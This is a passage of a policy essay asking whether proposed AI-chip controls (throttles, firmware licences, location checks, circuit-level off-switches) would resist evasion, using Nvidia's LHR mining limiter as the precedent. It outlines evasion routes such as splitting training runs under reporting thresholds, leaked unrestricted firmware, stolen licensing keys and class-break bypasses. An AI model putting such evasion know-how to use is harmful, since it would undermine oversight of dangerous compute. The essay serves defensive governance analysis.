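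In *Hardware Mechanisms to Dynamically Throttle AI Performance*, Ma and Forzani (2026) propose slowing a chip down while it runs, mainly by restricting its L2 cache, the fast memory that all its processing cores share. In simulations of an Nvidia A100, restricting a single resource reduced the speed of language model calculations by up to 80%. Most of the other programs they tested slowed much less.

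None of the licensing or throttling designs is in general use. Ansari considers software location checks possible in the near term but says hardware off-switches still need research. CNAS estimates that leading companies would need 18 months to four years to develop adequate security, and Ansari cites a further four years for the new chips to become widespread. For now, evidence of how owners would attack such restrictions has to come from other products.

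| | LHR | Location check | Licence checked by firmware | Embedded off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What it checks | Whether a program looks like mining | A signed reply and its timing | A signed licence | A signed licence, in thousands of circuits |
| If the check does not work | Card runs at full speed | Chip keeps running, but the authority notices | Chip slows or stops | Chip stops |
| Old software | Remained usable | Depends on the scheme | Blocked, if rollback protection works | Not part of the check |
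| What could unlock many chips | A download | A flaw that exposes private keys | Signed firmware without the check | A shared design flaw or a stolen licensing key |
| Likely attackers | Mining programmers | Smugglers and their customers | Smugglers, companies or states | A secret project with $1 billion, or a state |

### Checking a signature instead of a purpose

LHR had to infer what a program was for, and miners could adjust the program until the limiter no longer reacted. This trial and error produced the partial unlocks, but it would not work against a signature, which is either valid or invalid. An owner who produces a nearly correct forgery gains nothing and learns nothing about how to improve it. An attacker could still look for flaws in the circuits or software that check the signature.

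But a valid signature shows little about what the chip is doing. A chip in an approved country with a current licence could still be training a forbidden model. A regulator who wants to restrict particular uses has to classify the chip's work, which is the same problem Nvidia had with LHR.

According to Ansari, classifiers have identified AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model, using signals such as power consumption and memory traffic. Even that accuracy could produce many false warnings. Suppose that 100 of 10,000 jobs are AI training and that the classifier is right 95% of the time about both kinds of job. It would flag 95 of the training jobs and 495 of the others, so 84% of its warnings would be false.

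The 95% figure also comes from users who were not trying to hide anything, and nobody has systematically tested these classifiers on disguised work. O'Gara and colleagues expect evaders to add irrelevant calculations or divide a job among several data centres. Ansari cites a RAND calculation that a developer could have split the training of BLOOM, a language model that took 5.8 × 10^23 operations, into 58 jobs of 10^22 operations each to stay below a reporting threshold.

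Miners used similar tactics against LHR, but they lost less than a minute of mining with each failed attempt. A company that hides a training run from a regulator may get no feedback until an investigation begins. It would have far fewer chances to experiment, and each one could be expensive.

Ma and Forzani concentrate on the throttle and leave detecting dangerous activity to others. In LHR, the throttle was probably the strongest part. Miners avoided the lock, waited for it to clear or disabled the limiter, but there is no sign that anyone got a locked card to mine at full speed while the throttle was active. This fits Ma and Forzani's argument that rewriting a program recovers little speed once the chip is short of a resource. The episode gives less reason for confidence in the mechanism that decides when to apply the throttle.

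They suggest two possible triggers. The chip could classify the behaviour of the AI model running on it, which depends on progress in understanding how models work, or an outside authority could send the chip a signed command to slow down. Petrie points out that a command may never reach a chip that is in an unknown place, shielded from signals and disconnected from the internet.

### Restrictions that start switched on

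A licence avoids the problem of the lost command because the chip stops unless a message arrives. With an off-switch like Petrie's, an owner who cuts the connection or crashes the licensing software ends up with a chip that does not work. LHR cards, by contrast, ran at full speed until the limiter detected mining, so a bypass only had to prevent the detection or switch off the response.

Requiring licences also makes faults more disruptive for honest owners. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that operators have time to restore a broken connection, and satellite links or hand-carried storage devices for emergencies. But a chip's licence allowance returns to zero whenever it loses power, so a data centre would need new licences for every chip after a power cut.

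False alarms are another problem. The largest AI training runs use more than 100,000 chips. If an anti-tampering sensor wrongly disabled each chip only once in ten years on average, a cluster of 100,000 would still lose about 27 chips a day:

100,000 ÷ (10 × 365) ≈ 27

A more severe restriction is also harder to offset with extra chips. At half speed, two locked gaming cards did the work of one unrestricted card, and many miners found that acceptable. At the 20% speed in Ma and Forzani's strongest result, an owner would need five chips to do the work of one unrestricted chip. At RAND's 1%, the owner would need 100, which would make an unlicensed chip nearly worthless for serious work.

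A more severe restriction also makes a bypass more valuable. For hardware of the same price, unlocking a chip that runs at 1% of its full speed is worth almost twice as much as unlocking a card that runs at 50%, because it recovers 99% of the computing power rather than half. The more severe restriction would need to be correspondingly harder to break.

### The Chip Security Act and Nvidia's objection to kill switches

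The best-known American bill on the subject, Senator Tom Cotton's Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, would require much less than an off-switch. According to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*, high-performance AI chips would need security mechanisms before export, which could include regular location checks over the internet. Exporters would have to report credible evidence that someone had diverted a chip, tampered with it or used it without authorisation.

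The bill would not require a chip to stop working in the wrong country. CAIS Action Fund, which supports the bill, quotes a clause that rules out requiring mechanisms that may hinder a chip's functions, "such as a kill switch or geofencing mechanism". The group says a software update could add location checks accurate to about 50 miles without changing the hardware.

An owner might find it easy to remove software like this, but the server would then stop receiving replies, which would itself be a warning. With LHR, Nvidia could not detect a successful bypass, and no inspector visited the mining farms. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that regulators could assume a chip is in a forbidden location whenever the measurements cannot rule that out. The location scheme's success would then depend heavily on whether anyone followed up the warnings, and on what they could do about a chip already abroad.

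Nvidia opposes kill switches. In August 2025 its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that a built-in way to disable chips would be a vulnerability that hackers and hostile governments could exploit. Nvidia has been more open to voluntary location checks. In December 2025 it was developing optional monitoring software for data centre operators, which could show where their chips were.

This position is in obvious tension with Nvidia's decision to limit its own customers' cards in 2021. However, LHR only slowed one kind of program and did not let anyone disable a card remotely. An off-switch for data centre chips would be a much more attractive target for attackers. Petrie acknowledges that if an attacker destroyed every copy of the licensing keys, all the chips that depended on them would become permanently unusable, and he recommends keeping backups in several places.

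LHR offers little evidence on Nvidia's objection, because no outsiders are known to have used the limiter to sabotage other people's cards. A closer precedent is the Clipper chip, which the US National Security Agency developed in the 1990s so that authorised officials could listen to encrypted calls. O'Gara and colleagues say it was never widely adopted, partly because of privacy concerns and partly because weaknesses in the technology could have led to leaks.

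### Signed software without the restriction

CNAS proposes a security module that blocks a chip from operating unless its firmware is up to date. Owners of LHR cards could decline an update that restored the limit, but owners of chips with this module would have to install such an update to keep their chips running.

An earlier paper by Petrie, *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (2024), argues that some existing chips could support licensing within about a year through a firmware change. These chips would need to verify firmware signatures, block older firmware versions, and have secure memory that keeps its contents without power. Public documents suggest that the H100 has all three features.

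This proposal is the most vulnerable to the mistake that defeated the mining limit on the first LHR cards. If a manufacturer signed test firmware that lacked a licence check and then leaked it, owners could install that version and keep it. Rollback protection might not help, because it blocks only versions older than the installed one, and a leaked test version could be newer.

Requiring current firmware would help only if the leaked firmware could not bypass the requirement. A separate security module could enforce it, for instance by not renewing the licence of a chip with unapproved firmware.

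Petrie's later design moves the licence check out of firmware and into permanent circuits, which use a permanent public key. A driver or firmware release therefore can't disable the check or repair it. If someone stole the corresponding private key, every chip with that public key would accept the thief's licences for as long as the chip worked.

Chip companies do lose secrets, as Nvidia did in the 2022 theft. Petrie suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each licence and using different keys for different batches of chips. If a manufacturer divided a million chips into 20 equal batches, one stolen key would unlock 50,000.

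### Bypasses that work on every chip

Security engineers call a bypass that works on every unit of a product a class break. Its importance is easiest to see from the average cost of unlocking a chip:

cost per chip = (cost of developing the bypass ÷ number of chips) + cost of applying it to each chip

For LHR, the second term was close to zero because owners only had to download a program. Suppose a bypass for an AI chip costs $10 million to develop and the attacker has 10,000 chips. If software can apply the bypass, the cost is $1,000 per chip. If a laboratory has to spend another $50,000 modifying each chip, the cost rises to $51,000 per chip, and the attacker might do better to rent computing power elsewhere.

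Petrie's design tries to make the second term large. An attacker with a focused ion beam, a tool that can cut and rewire tiny circuits, would have to make thousands of precise edits on every chip. Suppose each edit succeeds 99.9% of the time and a failure ruins the chip. The chance of getting through all 10,000 blocks is:

0.999^10,000 ≈ 0.000045, or about 1 in 22,000

The calculation assumes that the attacker must defeat each block separately. If all the blocks share a logical flaw, one trick could work on every block of every chip, and the number of blocks would no longer matter. The LHR episode is most relevant to this possibility because software defeated the limit.

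Ansari also doubts that 40,000 transistors per block are enough once designers add protection against voltage glitches (brief disturbances in the power supply that cause errors) and against attackers who deduce secrets from power consumption. But even blocks three times the size would take up only 1.5% of an H100.

One defence is to mix several designs on the same chip. Petrie sketches a block that uses no cryptography and instead stores 10,000 secret bits that the authority also knows. Each licence must contain 50 of these bits, and a new random number decides which ones. After 100 licences, an eavesdropper would know at most half the bits and would have to guess about 25. With a one-second delay between guesses, trying every combination would take:

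2^25 seconds ≈ 388 days

A mathematical breakthrough that defeated the ordinary licence signatures would not affect this block.

Using different chip designs could also limit a bypass to some of the chips in use. O'Gara and colleagues add that companies replace AI chips after about three years, so attackers would have to start again with each generation if manufacturers fixed the old flaws. LHR v3 provided little of this protection. It held miners below 90% of full speed for only a few days after the first full unlocks, probably because it still had much in common with the earlier versions.

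Some restrictions could fail even without a class break. One proposal would allow fast connections only within small, fixed groups of chips, to stop owners from combining many chips into a supercomputer. O'Gara and colleagues point out that a few compromised devices might be able to bridge the groups. An attacker could then spend a lot on compromising each of those devices and leave the rest alone.

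### Attackers with more money than miners

Miners wanted a few extra dollars a day from each card, and small software teams did most of the work of bypassing the limit. Petrie wants restrictions on AI chips to withstand a secret project that has $1 billion to unlock at least 10,000 chips, or up to $100,000 per chip. Petrie's more ambitious aim is for them to withstand a state that has physical access to the chips and may have had people involved in their design or manufacture.

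Ansari divides attackers into companies, well-funded groups and states. He expects companies to look for flaws in software and licence checks rather than modify chips, and thinks signed firmware and secure start-up procedures could in principle stop them. Mining programmers behaved much as he predicts companies would, but firmware signing did not stop them, because they apparently got past the limiter without changing the firmware.

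Nobody publicly broke the firmware signatures until after Ethereum mining had ended. LHR is therefore poor evidence that owners can quickly break a signature check, although attackers may have had less reason to try once they had found easier ways around the limit.

Intel's SGX gives stronger reason to doubt the checks themselves. It creates a protected area in a processor, meant to keep data secret even from the computer's owner, and Ansari lists a series of attacks that bypassed its protections. Nvidia's H100 has similar features, but RAND found they do not protect the chip's operation from physical attack. Nvidia designed them for cloud computing, where the company that holds the chip is usually not the attacker.

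Ansari argues that even states could not modify large numbers of chips one by one, and would do better to plant a weakness during design or manufacture. That is probably right for edits inside a chip, but simpler physical work can be done at scale. O'Gara and colleagues cite reports from November 2023 of assembly lines converting gaming graphics cards for use in AI data centres. Designers should therefore expect attackers to replace or rewire anything outside the chip, such as a separate security module on the circuit board.

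Attackers who must avoid being caught are easier to deter. Miners discussed their bypasses openly, and developers advertised them. A company that has promised to follow the rules would risk more by tampering with its chips if inspectors could open its servers. Ansari therefore favours chips on which tampering leaves visible traces, like the seals nuclear inspectors use, over trying to make protection perfect. Some designs also destroy a chip's keys when a sensor detects tampering, so a failed experiment could ruin the whole chip.

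### How well the analogy holds

The strongest reason to expect AI chip restrictions to fail like LHR is that Nvidia lost despite its many advantages. It designed the chip, signed the firmware and wrote the only driver most owners could use, yet small teams with a modest financial motive defeated the limit. An AI chip is worth far more than a gaming card, and the people who want to unlock one may have government support.

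The manufacturer could also have less incentive to make the restriction work. CNAS (2024) proposed that the US government exempt exported chips from new restrictions if they had an approved set of security features. A company would then benefit as soon as it installed the features, even if someone later defeated them. Nvidia had some commercial reasons of its own to want LHR to work, and O'Gara and colleagues mention one that might apply to AI chips too. Some customers train AI on large numbers of gaming cards, against Nvidia's terms, and a restriction could push them towards its data centre products.

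LHR lacked the expiring licences and online checks that the better AI proposals depend on, and it had to recognise a workload that programmers could rearrange. Nvidia also had to avoid annoying gamers, who owned the same cards as the miners. High-end AI chips made up less than 0.00025% of all chips produced in 2023, according to O'Gara and colleagues, and most are in large data centres. A government could plausibly register and inspect them, which nobody could have done for gaming cards in people's homes.

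These differences matter least for proposals to classify AI workloads, which is close to what LHR attempted. Its failure is a good reason to doubt that a classifier would work against owners who want to evade it. Licensing by firmware is a better design, but a single signed release with a mistake in it could still defeat it. The comparison is weakest for location checks that alert a human investigator and for off-switches built into the circuits. Nobody needed to attack an RTX 30 chip physically to mine at full speed, so the episode provides almost no evidence about whether those circuits would withstand an attack by a well-equipped laboratory.

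Testing could reduce some of that uncertainty before anyone relies on the chips. CNAS recommends a public prize for finding flaws in the security features of today's AI chips, and government programmes that pay experts to attack new ones. LHR was tested publicly only after the cards were on sale, by people who profited from the flaws they found.
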